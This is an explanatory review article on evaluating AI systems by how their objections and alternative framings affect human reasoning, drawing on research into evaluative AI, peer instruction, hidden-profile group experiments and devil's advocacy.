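# Evaluating AI as a generator of considerations rather than a source of answers

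## What does it mean to judge an AI by the considerations it raises?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can help a person think by supplying an answer, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a verdict on an argument. It can also supply considerations that help the person reach their own answer, such as an objection to their plan, a fact they overlooked or another way to pose the question. Researchers have established methods for checking answers, but far fewer for finding out whether an objection helped the person who heard it.

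A consideration is anything that bears on a judgement without settling it. An objection, or critique, is a consideration raised against a stated position or plan. An alternative framing poses the question differently and so changes what counts as relevant. For example, a council deciding which bridge to build would consider different facts if it asked how people should cross the river. An AI critic is a system that its users or designers have set up to raise objections rather than give answers.

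Evaluators can test an AI system's accuracy by comparing its output with an answer key. They can also test its effect on a person's reasoning, by recording what the person thinks before and after hearing the AI and asking whether the judgement, or the thinking behind it, improved. Machine-learning researchers mostly run accuracy tests. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) describe the convention that a problem counts as solved when the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. They would keep such tests, but they hold that tests of a person and an AI working together measure something different. They propose cheap standalone benchmarks for screening, simulated users for quick design work, and real participants for systems close to release. Accuracy tests are more common largely because recruiting and measuring people takes far longer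 than running a system on a fixed set of questions.

The two tests can give very different results. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in the United Kingdom read short accounts of a patient's symptoms and said what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some worked with one of three large language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models were given the full accounts directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the group without them did better. Part of the trouble was that people left out symptoms, but they also failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were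 correct. The conditions people finally wrote down were correct 38.7% of the time, hardly better than if they had chosen from the conversation at random. The models date from 2024, and later ones may draw out symptoms better.

The divergence sometimes favours the user. In *ChatBench* (2025), where the same people answered questions first alone and then with an AI, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. With the weaker of two models, people and AI together beat the AI alone on 44% of questions and did worse than it on 39%. Participants in both experiments could simply take the AI's answer, so the results are better evidence about the gap between the tests than about the value of considerations. An experiment by Chen and Chan, summarised by Kulveit and colleagues, comes closer to measuring that value. Non-experts who used a language model as a "sounding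 board" for their own drafts produced work nearer to expert quality, while experts who let the model write the draft did worse.

### The bridge forecast

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a new bridge will open on its announced date at 80%, and an AI critic raises three points. The first is that the steel supplier delivered late on its last two bridges, which is true and relevant to the date. The second is that the contract lets the builder finish ninety days late without penalty, which is false. The third is that residents dislike the colour of the railings, which is irrelevant to the date. The forecaster opens the contract to check the second claim and finds no such clause, but she does find one that forbids opening the bridge before an independent engineer has certified a load test. She calls the site and learns that nobody has booked the test.

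A grader running an accuracy test gives a mark to each objection that is true and relevant. Only the objection about the steel earns one, and the grader has no reason to distinguish between the other two, about the contract and the railings. The critic's precision, the share of its objections that are valid, is one in three.

Judging the points by the forecaster's own record gives a different result. Suppose the news about the steel moves her from 80% to 70%, the missing load test moves her to 50%, and the point about the railings takes ten minutes of her time without changing her forecast. Suppose also that a fully informed person would say 50%. Forecasters often measure themselves by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the real chance of an event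 is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). For the bridge, this is 0.34 at a forecast of 80%, 0.29 at 70% and 0.25 at 50%. The true point about the steel therefore improved her expected score by 0.05, the false one about the contract improved it by 0.04, and the one about the railings did not change it.

The outcome for one bridge is weak evidence of which forecast was better. If the bridge opens on time, the original 80% forecast scores 0.04 and the better-informed 50% forecast scores 0.25. Evaluators therefore need many forecasts, which also let them examine calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a forecaster is right. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about eight in ten happen.

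The claim about the contract is a wrong objection, meaning that its claim is false or its inference fails, whatever its effect on the person who hears it. The remark about the railings is a spurious concern, meaning a wrong or irrelevant objection that takes up attention and brings no benefit. Whether an objection is spurious therefore depends partly on what happens after it is raised. If the forecaster had read the contract and found nothing, the ninety-day claim would have been a spurious concern too. If she had believed it without checking, she might have cut her forecast to 50% for a false reason. The critic's words are the same in all these cases, so grading the words can't distinguish between them.

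### Questions without an answer key

Whether a bridge opens on schedule can be checked on the day, but many questions can't be checked this way. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible true answer to check against and no widely accepted method for resolving it, yet people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, and so are most questions in ethics. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not, because experiments can settle it, and neither are mathematical questions, because proofs can settle them. Some subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, what makes a voting rule fair is a conceptual question, but a proof can settle whether a given list of requirements contradicts itself.

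An AI's conclusion on a conceptual question cannot be tested for accuracy, because there is no known answer to check it against. Cooper and colleagues claim that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially in light of what someone has already said. In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall, and Bob objects that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the objection is sensible if Alice has not addressed it, and nearly irrelevant if she has limited her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues admit that this thesis is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important. For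 the further thesis that evaluating arguments brings people closer to the right conclusion, they offer only the observation that people do reason towards conclusions this way, which is weaker support.

A second reason to look beyond an AI's conclusion is that a person can accept a true conclusion without understanding what justifies it. A 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog considers someone who lets a language model fill in a philosophical essay and ends up believing something true. Following John Stuart Mill, the post argues that a person who remembers a true claim but not its justification may hold little more than a form of words. The danger is acute in philosophy, where one can construct a superficially persuasive and logically valid argument for almost any position and for its negation. The reasoning test therefore can't just check whether an AI changed a person's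 mind, since that doesn't show that it improved their reasoning. The test matters most on these questions, but they are also where it is hardest to run, because no Brier score can measure whether Alice was right to be persuaded.

### Evaluative AI and the provocateur

Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, came to the idea through the failures of decision-support software. In experiments, people often ignored sound recommendations or followed bad ones, and explanations helped little because few people engaged with them. The software's designers had assumed that people would weigh each recommendation, read its explanation, and follow the recommendation when it was good. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always announces the right decision and defends it. Prudence asks what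 you propose, gives evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you suggest, and never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster.

Miller calls software modelled on Prudence "evaluative AI". In a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and recommends none of them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support it, and that its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it. Miller includes the evidence against a diagnosis because of Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything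 did not do much better.

Miller concedes that people who skip explanations may skip evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. Evaluative AI therefore suits infrequent, high-stakes decisions where the decision-maker has time to explore. The vote for Prudence is weak evidence because the audience was choosing what it thought it would like, and in one of the experiments Miller cites, people least liked the designs that most reduced their over-reliance on the machine.

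Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research reached a similar position in the context of office work. His 2024 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, opens with a professor asking a chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot returns a fair-sounding consensus, and Sarkar observes that "correct" and "incorrect" are the wrong words for judging it. A historian would ask who constructed the account, from which sources, and how other accounts differ. Sarkar proposes AI as a "provocateur" that prompts users to consider where a report's arguments are thin, what it assumes, and whether the work is worth doing at all, rather than writing the report for them. He warns that constant criticism would frustrate users, and he lists benchmark tasks for provocateurs among the things still missing.

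The argument also applies outside history. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that a summary may contain no factual errors and still leave out what mattered. They expect developers to keep reducing plain errors, and they think the more lasting risk is that people stop examining work that looks right to them.

For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers in the United States, and none thought that the models of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking. They called the models "bland", "boring" and "cowardly". Some had talked a model into contradicting itself within a single session, and others complained that it never asked a question of its own. Ye and colleagues attribute these complaints to the models' lack of selfhood, meaning stable views from which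 to judge, and initiative, meaning goals that may differ from the user's. They propose three roles that would supply one or both. An Interlocutor has views and pursues its own questions, a Monitor has no fixed view but keeps bringing up neglected approaches and awkward questions of method, and a Respondent reacts to the user's idea from a definite standpoint. The interviews record what philosophers felt they gained and did not measure whether they reasoned better.

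### What followed

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) followed a panel of 16 philosophy scholars and students in China from 2023 to 2025. Each year the panel rated answers to philosophical questions without knowing which came from an AI and which from philosophers with doctorates. On a five-point scale, the AI's score rose from 2.85 to 4.35, while the philosophers' rose from 3.45 to 3.91. By the last year the AI scored higher on every dimension, including originality. Yet in interviews the panel grew more doubtful that the AI could think philosophically at all. Quality ratings would not capture the value one professor saw in the AI, which was as a "stimulant" that was most interesting when it made a mistake or an odd association.

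Experiments on evaluative AI have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis decided more accurately than people who received recommendations. They also relied less on the AI, but sometimes ignored it when it was right. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such gain. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median. Those who could call up evidence on both sides had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.230, against 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's estimate, though the differences were not statistically significant. About a third of those who could call up evidence did not always look at both sides. The task was a weak test of Miller's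 proposal, which concerns high-stakes decisions by experts, and the AI's own score of 0.178 left little room for improvement.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked whether accuracy was the right thing to measure. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ between the designs, but the amount of evidence people wanted before they said yes did. They measured this threshold with the criterion *c* = −½[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)], where *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Recommendations lowered *c* by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no help, even when people could also explore other interpretations. Exploration without a recommendation left *c*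 about the same. Since people without help were very reluctant to say yes, a lower threshold need not be a fault; that depends on how harmful a false alarm would be. But groups with the same accuracy were making different mistakes, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

Work on the provocateur has stayed closer to design. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, had 24 people draw up shortlists with an AI that suggested criteria for ranking the candidates. Some of them also saw a critique of at most two sentences beside each criterion. The critiques could prompt people to think again, but the researchers found the effect hard to quantify. von Davier and Forlizzi (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, built critiques into two tools, one for interpreting art and one for privacy. They concluded from users'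 comments that provocations work better when they fit the subject and may need to adapt to the user's expertise. Miller's work has meanwhile turned towards theory. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose basing evaluative AI on computational argumentation, a branch of computer science that formally represents arguments and the attacks between them. Several AI models could then dispute a hypothesis in front of the person who has to decide.

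## How can a wrong objection improve someone's reasoning?

In the bridge example, the false claim about the contract helped partly by luck, because checking it led the forecaster to the load-test clause. Philosophers and psychologists have described four ways a wrong objection can help more dependably. Answering it makes people work out the reasons for their own view. Hearing it can prompt them to consider more options. In a group, it can keep members from agreeing too early and bring out facts that only one of them knows. And if it leads to a new estimate that is wrong in the opposite direction from the first, the two errors can cancel. Each of these depends on conditions that an AI critic might not meet.

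### Defending a view

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people should hear objections to an accepted opinion even if the opinion is wholly true and the objections are false. In his view, someone who never has to answer critics holds even a true opinion as a prejudice, without knowing what supports it, and in time forgets what it means. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side.

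A person who rebuts a false objection believes the same thing afterwards, but she can now say why she believes it and may have a better idea of how sure to be. A test that scores only her answers would not detect this benefit.

Some indirect evidence comes from peer instruction, a teaching method in which students answer a question alone, discuss it with a neighbour and then answer again. Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, followed 208 students through 86 multiple-choice questions in six university classes. The correlation between students' confidence and whether they were right rose from 0.40 before discussion to 0.48 after it. When partners disagreed, the odds of keeping a right answer were about 4.5 times the odds of keeping a wrong one, even after the researchers accounted for both partners' confidence. Tullis and Goldstone infer that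 explaining an answer to someone else reveals how coherent it is.

The discussions also led some students to give up right answers. Overall, 28% of initially wrong answers became right, and only 5% of initially right answers became wrong. But most of the students who were right had a partner who agreed with them. Among those whose partner disagreed, and was therefore wrong, 21% changed to a wrong answer.

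*Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts* (Versteeg, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2018) compared discussion with silently explaining one's answer to oneself, among 317 first-year medical students in Leiden. It reports that students who were right at first stayed right in 95% of cases after talking to a partner who was wrong, against 81% after explaining alone. The 95% figure, which would strongly support Mill, conflicts with the paper's own figures for pairs. Of the pairs that began with one right and one wrong student, 20% ended with both wrong, so at least a fifth of the right students in those pairs must have changed their answer. If the pair figures are correct, students kept right answers no more often after talking to a wrong partner than after explaining alone, and the loss was close to the one Tullis and Goldstone found.

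### A wider search

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth proposed in 1986 that dissent stimulates divergent thinking. As *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) summarises her theory, people who encounter a minority opinion look at all the available options, including some that neither they nor the dissenter had put forward. On this account, it matters little whether the dissenter is right, because the benefit comes from considering more options.

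In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth tells Schlitz that dissent also has a social effect. The majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time, and Nemeth attributes the majority's power to its unanimity. A single challenger breaks that unanimity and frees the others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is mistaken. Nemeth also holds that the challenger must sincerely disagree.

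Experiments have found that people who encounter dissenting opinions produce more and better solutions to problems. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn against applying those results to groups, because many participants read the dissent on paper and never had to argue with anyone. This is less of a worry for an AI critic, whose user typically reads the objections alone on a screen. Their other warning does apply. Much of the research on dissent in groups shows that it changes how people discuss a question, by making them more open-minded or less overconfident, but not that they then decide better.

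### Hidden profiles

To find out whether dissent improves decisions, researchers need a task with a right answer that the members of a group can reach together but not alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus devised such a task in 1985, and psychologists now call it a hidden profile. The group's combined information favours one option, but each member's share favours another. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best option, compared with 18% when the information was spread among the members.

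Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose one of four candidates as a pilot for long-distance flights. Each candidate had ten attributes, which the researchers divided as follows.

| Candidate | Full file | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| A, B and D | 4 good, 6 bad each | 4 good, 2 bad each |

All three members read every strength of candidates A, B and D, but each member read only two of each candidate's six weaknesses, and no two members read the same ones. The strengths of C were split in the same way. In pretests, 87% of students who saw the full file chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw one member's share.

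The students memorised their information, privately named a favourite candidate and handed back all their sheets. The experimenters formed the groups only afterwards, so they could control who disagreed with whom. Because there were three equally attractive wrong candidates, all three members of a group could disagree and all be wrong. Earlier experiments had been unable to separate disagreement from the presence of a correct opinion, because a group with more opinions was more likely to include the correct one. The groups knew that each member had some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best, and they had to decide unanimously.

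The researchers analysed 135 groups. In 19 of them, every member had the full file, and all 19 chose C. Of the 28 groups whose members all started with the same wrong candidate, 2 (7%) chose C. Of the 46 groups split among wrong candidates, 12 (26%) chose C, as did 26 of the 42 split groups (62%) in which one member favoured C. A correct dissenter was therefore much more useful than a wrong one, but the 12 groups that chose C after splitting among wrong candidates had settled on a candidate none of their members preferred at first. The success rate did not depend on whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

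Arguing for the wrong pilot could help a group choose the right one by bringing up facts that only one member knows. Suppose Ann favours pilot A and Ben favours pilot B, but C is the best candidate. To argue against B, Ann mentions two weaknesses that only she has read about, and Ben does the same with A. Both are wrong about whom to hire, but the facts they use are true. Once they have shared enough of these facts, A and B both look worse than C.

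Recordings of the discussions support this kind of explanation. Groups whose members already agree tend to stop talking once they have compared favourites. In one such group, the students named their preferences and chose a pilot without mentioning any facts about the candidates. On average, groups with any disagreement talked for 25.8 minutes, compared with 15.2 for groups without it. They also mentioned more of the available information (71% compared with 54%) and repeated each item about twice as often. The researchers combined these three measures into a score for discussion intensity.

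They then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a cause works through an intermediate step by checking whether its effect shrinks when that step is held constant. Disagreement over the wrong candidates had a standardised effect of 0.235 on choosing C, where 0 would mean no relation. When they held the amount of talk about C constant, this effect fell to 0.063, too small to distinguish from zero. Disagreement also had an effect of 0.263 on the amount of talk about C, which vanished when they held discussion intensity constant. They measured intensity here only from talk about A, B and D, to avoid counting talk about C twice. On their account, disagreement led to a longer and fuller discussion, more of which concerned C, and this made the group more likely to notice C's strengths. Disagreeing groups were also less inclined to repeat facts that everyone knew or that suited the speaker,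 but this explained less of the result.

The analysis is consistent with that account but doesn't prove it. The researchers controlled who disagreed, but not how long the groups talked or what they talked about. A group that began to lean towards C for some other reason would also have talked about C more.

### From groups to an AI critic

The most important comparison for wrong objections, 26% against 7%, is statistically fragile. Its *p*-value was .044, meaning that if disagreement made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 4 of every 100 such experiments. If one fewer of the 46 split groups had found C, the *p*-value would have been about .07, above the usual threshold of .05.

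Earlier results were also less encouraging. In 1985, Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving half of each four-person group information that favoured one wrong option and the other half information that favoured a different wrong one. Only 12% of these groups chose the best option, compared with 24% of groups whose members' information all favoured the same wrong option. But this is weak evidence against a benefit from disagreement, because the manipulation seems to have largely failed. According to a later count by Felix Brodbeck and colleagues, at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences. In Brodbeck's own experiment, published in 2002, groups succeeded 0% of the time when their members agreed, 5% when one member dissented and 50% when all three disagreed. However, the experiment offered only three options, so one member of each group that fully disagreed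 favoured the right one.

Groups with disagreement also talked for about ten minutes longer, which might explain their better decisions. Groups that agreed might have done as well if someone had told them to keep talking, but only a control group matched for time could show this. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues doubt that time explains the difference, because in several earlier hidden-profile experiments more intense discussion alone did not lead to better decisions. If they are wrong, telling people to deliberate longer might help as much as an AI critic.

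The largest obstacle to applying the result to AI is that the students held real facts that nobody else in their group had. A wrong argument was useful because it drew those facts out. A person working alone with an AI critic has no colleagues to supply missing facts. A wrong objection can still remind them of something they know but haven't considered, or prompt them to look something up, as it did with the bridge contract. But it can do neither if they know nothing relevant and have no way to check.

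The AI may itself have facts that the user lacks. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT about the "too much choice effect", the finding that people with more options often fail to choose or are less satisfied with their choice. The chatbot explained the effect, gave evidence for it and advised on how to avoid it, but mentioned no contrary evidence, although an analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of virtually zero. When Hills asked "could you be wrong?", it described the controversy. Like the unshared facts about the pilots, the missing information was already available, and a general question brought it out. Hills tested a model that was current in July 2025 and did not measure whether anyone's judgement improved. The example also suggests that users don't need a false objection to get a true fact from an AI, since they can ask for the fact directly.

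### Errors that cancel

A wrong objection can also help without adding any new facts. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100 and a person first estimates 130. An objection convinces her that this is much too high, so she makes a second estimate of 60. The second estimate is worse, off by 40 rather than 30, but the average of the two is 95, which is off by only 5.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, worked out how wrong a second estimate can be before averaging stops helping. Suppose the first estimate is too high by *e* and the second misses by *f*, which is negative if the second is too low. The error of the average is (*e* + *f*)/2, which is smaller in size than *e* whenever *f* lies between −3*e* and *e*. In the example, any second estimate between 10 and 130 would help. The second estimate can be almost three times as wrong as the first if it errs in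 the opposite direction, but it must be more accurate than the first if it errs in the same direction.

This works only if the person combines the estimates. If the objection persuades her to replace 130 with 60, she ends up further from the truth.

A person can also supply the opposing estimate herself. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued in *Considering the opposite* that several biases come from failing to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased.

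Herzog and Hertwig turned this advice into a procedure they call dialectical bootstrapping. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events. Half the students then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and estimate again. Averaging their two estimates reduced their error by 4.1%. The other students guessed again without these instructions, and averaging reduced their error by 0.3%. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's would have reduced it by 7.1%, so arguing with oneself reduced error about half as much as asking someone else would have. About a quarter of the students who used the procedure became less accurate.

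Researchers dispute how much of this gain came from considering the opposite. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, reanalysed the data and pointed out that students who just guessed again often repeated their first answer, which leaves nothing to average. They did so in about 20% of cases, compared with 1% for students who considered the opposite. The advantage disappeared on accuracy measures that did not depend on how often people repeated themselves. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, conceded that the result depends on the measure. They defended theirs by arguing that people's reluctance to move from a first answer is psychologically real, and that the exercise was meant to overcome it. Both sides accept that averaging two of one's own estimates helps, but they disagree about whether an opposing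 argument adds anything to a second guess.

The arithmetic is better supported for crowds. *Extremizing Judgements Produces More Inaccurate Individuals but Wiser Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas, 2023) starts from the mathematical identity that the squared error of a crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. For the estimates 130 and 60, the average squared error is 1,250 and the variance is 1,225, which leaves a squared error of 25, so the average is off by 5. A crowd can therefore become more accurate while its members become less accurate, as long as the variance of their estimates grows by more than their average squared error.

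The researchers produced that result on purpose by having half the participants consider a number that was far too low, and the other half one that was far too high, before making an estimate. For the height of the Eiffel Tower, the numbers might be 10 metres and 1,000 metres. People's estimates moved towards the number they had seen, an effect called anchoring. In three experiments, the individual estimates got worse but their average got better. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* (2024), a later version of the paper, covers four experiments with 1,362 adults.

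No participant reasoned better in these experiments, and the researchers, rather than the participants, combined the estimates. The misleading numbers also had to push estimates in opposite directions for the errors to cancel. An AI critic that gave thousands of users the same false objection would push all their errors in the same direction, and averaging could not remove them.

### Students who are all wrong

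Mill may have been too quick to exclude mathematics, at least for people who are still learning it. In *Two wrongs may make a right ... If they argue together!*, Schwarz, Neuman and Biezuner (2000) studied low-achieving tenth-graders who made systematic mistakes when comparing decimals. Suppose, for example, that one student thinks the longer decimal is always larger and another thinks the shorter one is. The first will be right that 0.45 is larger than 0.3, and the second will be right that 0.4 is larger than 0.125, but both will have a bad reason.

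The researchers had students work in pairs on a task that brought such conflicts to the surface, and tested them individually two days later. In each of the seven pairs whose members had different misconceptions, at least one student now reasoned correctly. Pairs who shared a misconception did not change. In the four pairs that put a wrong student with a right one, only one wrong student improved. These samples are tiny, but the researchers confirmed the main effect with 72 more students. They concluded that two wrong students can correct each other if they disagree, use different strategies and have some way to test their claims, which in this case was a calculator.

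Smith, Wood and colleagues (2009), in *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions*, found a similar effect in a university genetics course. Students discussed one question and then individually answered a new one on the same concept, so they could not succeed by copying a neighbour's answer. They did better on the new question even when nobody in their group had known the answer to the original one. However, Tips for Teachers' *Research Bite #73* points out that every student took part in a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from meeting the same concept twice.

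The Leiden experiment did include students who worked alone, and its results are less favourable. Versteeg and colleagues found that students who were wrong became right in 19% of cases after talking to a partner who was also wrong, and in 22% after explaining their answer to themselves. It also made little difference whether the partners began with the same wrong answer. Both became right in 14% of the pairs that did and 18% of the pairs that didn't. These results may differ from those of the decimals study partly because students in that study had a calculator, which could show either partner at once that their rule had failed.

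## Does an objection work if nobody believes it?

In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, the students who argued for the wrong pilots actually preferred them. But an AI critic produces objections because someone has set it up to do so, and its user usually knows this.

People have long been assigned to raise objections they may not believe. In 1587 the Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate, whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional position in 1983, and when it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited a sincere critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her. Charlan Nemeth, who tells this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*, thinks that only sincere critics do much good. But management researchers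 have tested assigned critics for decades and mostly found them useful.

### Arranged disagreement

A devil's advocate argues against a proposal whether or not they believe the objections. They question the assumptions behind it, and the group then keeps, revises or drops it. Dialectical inquiry also requires a counter-proposal built on opposing assumptions, and the group debates both plans before deciding. Suppose a firm wants to open a shop in a new town because it expects rents there to stay low. A devil's advocate would challenge the rent forecast. In a dialectical inquiry, someone would assume that rents will rise and propose selling online instead.

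Researchers usually compare groups that use these procedures with groups that have no arranged conflict. "Consensus" groups talk until they agree, and "expert" groups receive a recommendation with no critique attached. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both procedures with consensus in 1986. Groups that used either procedure produced better recommendations and better supporting assumptions than the consensus groups did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

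Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found much the same among middle managers. Those who used either conflict procedure made better decisions and reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but accepted the outcome less. The two procedures worked equally well. With practice, the managers made better and faster decisions under all three approaches and reacted more favourably to them.

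Other researchers disagreed about which procedure was better. Schwenk pooled the experiments' results to settle the dispute in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989), and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. His second meta-analysis, in 1990, found devil's advocacy more effective than the expert approach, but the case for dialectical inquiry was less clear. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reported that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations than groups in either of the other two conditions.

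*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from the half-century after Mason's first work on dialectical inquiry. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, but the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Most participants in the experiments were students, while the field studies involved practising managers whose leaders took part. Leadership might explain some of the difference, though one company's success is weak evidence that the procedure caused it.

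Structured disagreement may not always make people less satisfied. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments with a business game, one with final-year students and one with experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions than devil's advocacy or consensus, and the players were more satisfied with it.

The advocate's tone also matters. In *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995), participants read a critique presented as a consultant's report, written either objectively or in an emotional, "carping" style. Those who read the objective version made better decisions. Face-to-face groups that read the carping version considered the fewest alternatives and reached the worst solutions, but needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree. An unpleasant critic may therefore shorten a discussion,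 whereas disagreement in the pilot experiment seemed to help by making the discussion longer and fuller. People who worked alone or by computer considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups, which is mildly encouraging for written criticism from an AI.

### The same words under two labels

Nemeth wanted to know whether an assigned critic could reproduce the effects of a sincere one. In an experiment she began in 1998 with three graduate students at Berkeley, four people sat at a table behind partitions and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for "pain and suffering" in an injury case, choosing among eight bands from $1–$75,000 to over $525,000. Pretests had shown that people would choose a low sum, and every participant's choice was below $150,000.

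Each participant then read arguments that seemed to come from the other three people, though the researchers had written them all in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. In one condition the third, person B, agreed too. In the other two, B made identical arguments for high compensation. Some participants understood these to be B's real opinion, and others understood that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

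Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Coders counted the thoughts, separated original ideas from paraphrases of the reading, and noted whether they favoured the person's own position or considered both sides. People who had faced sincere dissent generally had the most original thoughts, and they considered both sides evenly. People who had faced the devil's advocate did not, and they listed more thoughts defending their original position than the first group did.

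Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate seems to have the opposite of its intended effect, by helping people convince themselves that they were right. That conclusion goes further than the comparison she reports, which is between assigned and sincere dissent. People who heard an assigned critic may have defended their views more than those who heard a sincere one, but still less than those who heard no critic.

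B's real opinion was unknown, so participants may have suspected that B secretly agreed with them. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this possibility in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem on screen for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice who typed objections from a script. The accomplice was a dissenter for some participants and a devil's advocate for the rest. Those with a devil's advocate knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, knew that she believed it, or did not know her view. The participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored their number and quality.

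Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy, which did not differ from one another. Most surprisingly, the advantage disappeared even when the devil's advocate believed her own case. She had held the same view as the sincere dissenter from the beginning, everyone knew it, and she used the same words. The only difference was that someone had asked her to play the role.

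### Why the two literatures disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison. The management researchers mostly found that an assigned critic is better than no critic, while Nemeth found that an assigned critic is not as good as a sincere one. Both findings can be true. Every condition that Nemeth describes in the second experiment included a dissenter, so the experiment cannot show whether a devil's advocate is better than no dissenter.

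The researchers also measured different things. Those who ran the management experiments scored the decision, while Nemeth and her colleagues scored the thoughts people listed and the solutions they proposed. More solutions give a group more to choose from, but the group can still choose badly. Balanced thoughts about an injury claim are not necessarily more accurate, and there is no correct sum for pain and suffering to compare them with. The decision scores have limits too. Nobody carries out the business strategies, so their "quality" is usually a rater's opinion.

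In some of the management experiments, it may also have been less obvious that the critic was playing a role. Someone who reads a critical consultant's report has little reason to think the consultant is pretending. This can't explain all of the results, because in other experiments, including those of Schweiger and colleagues, group members played the critic themselves and still made better decisions than consensus groups.

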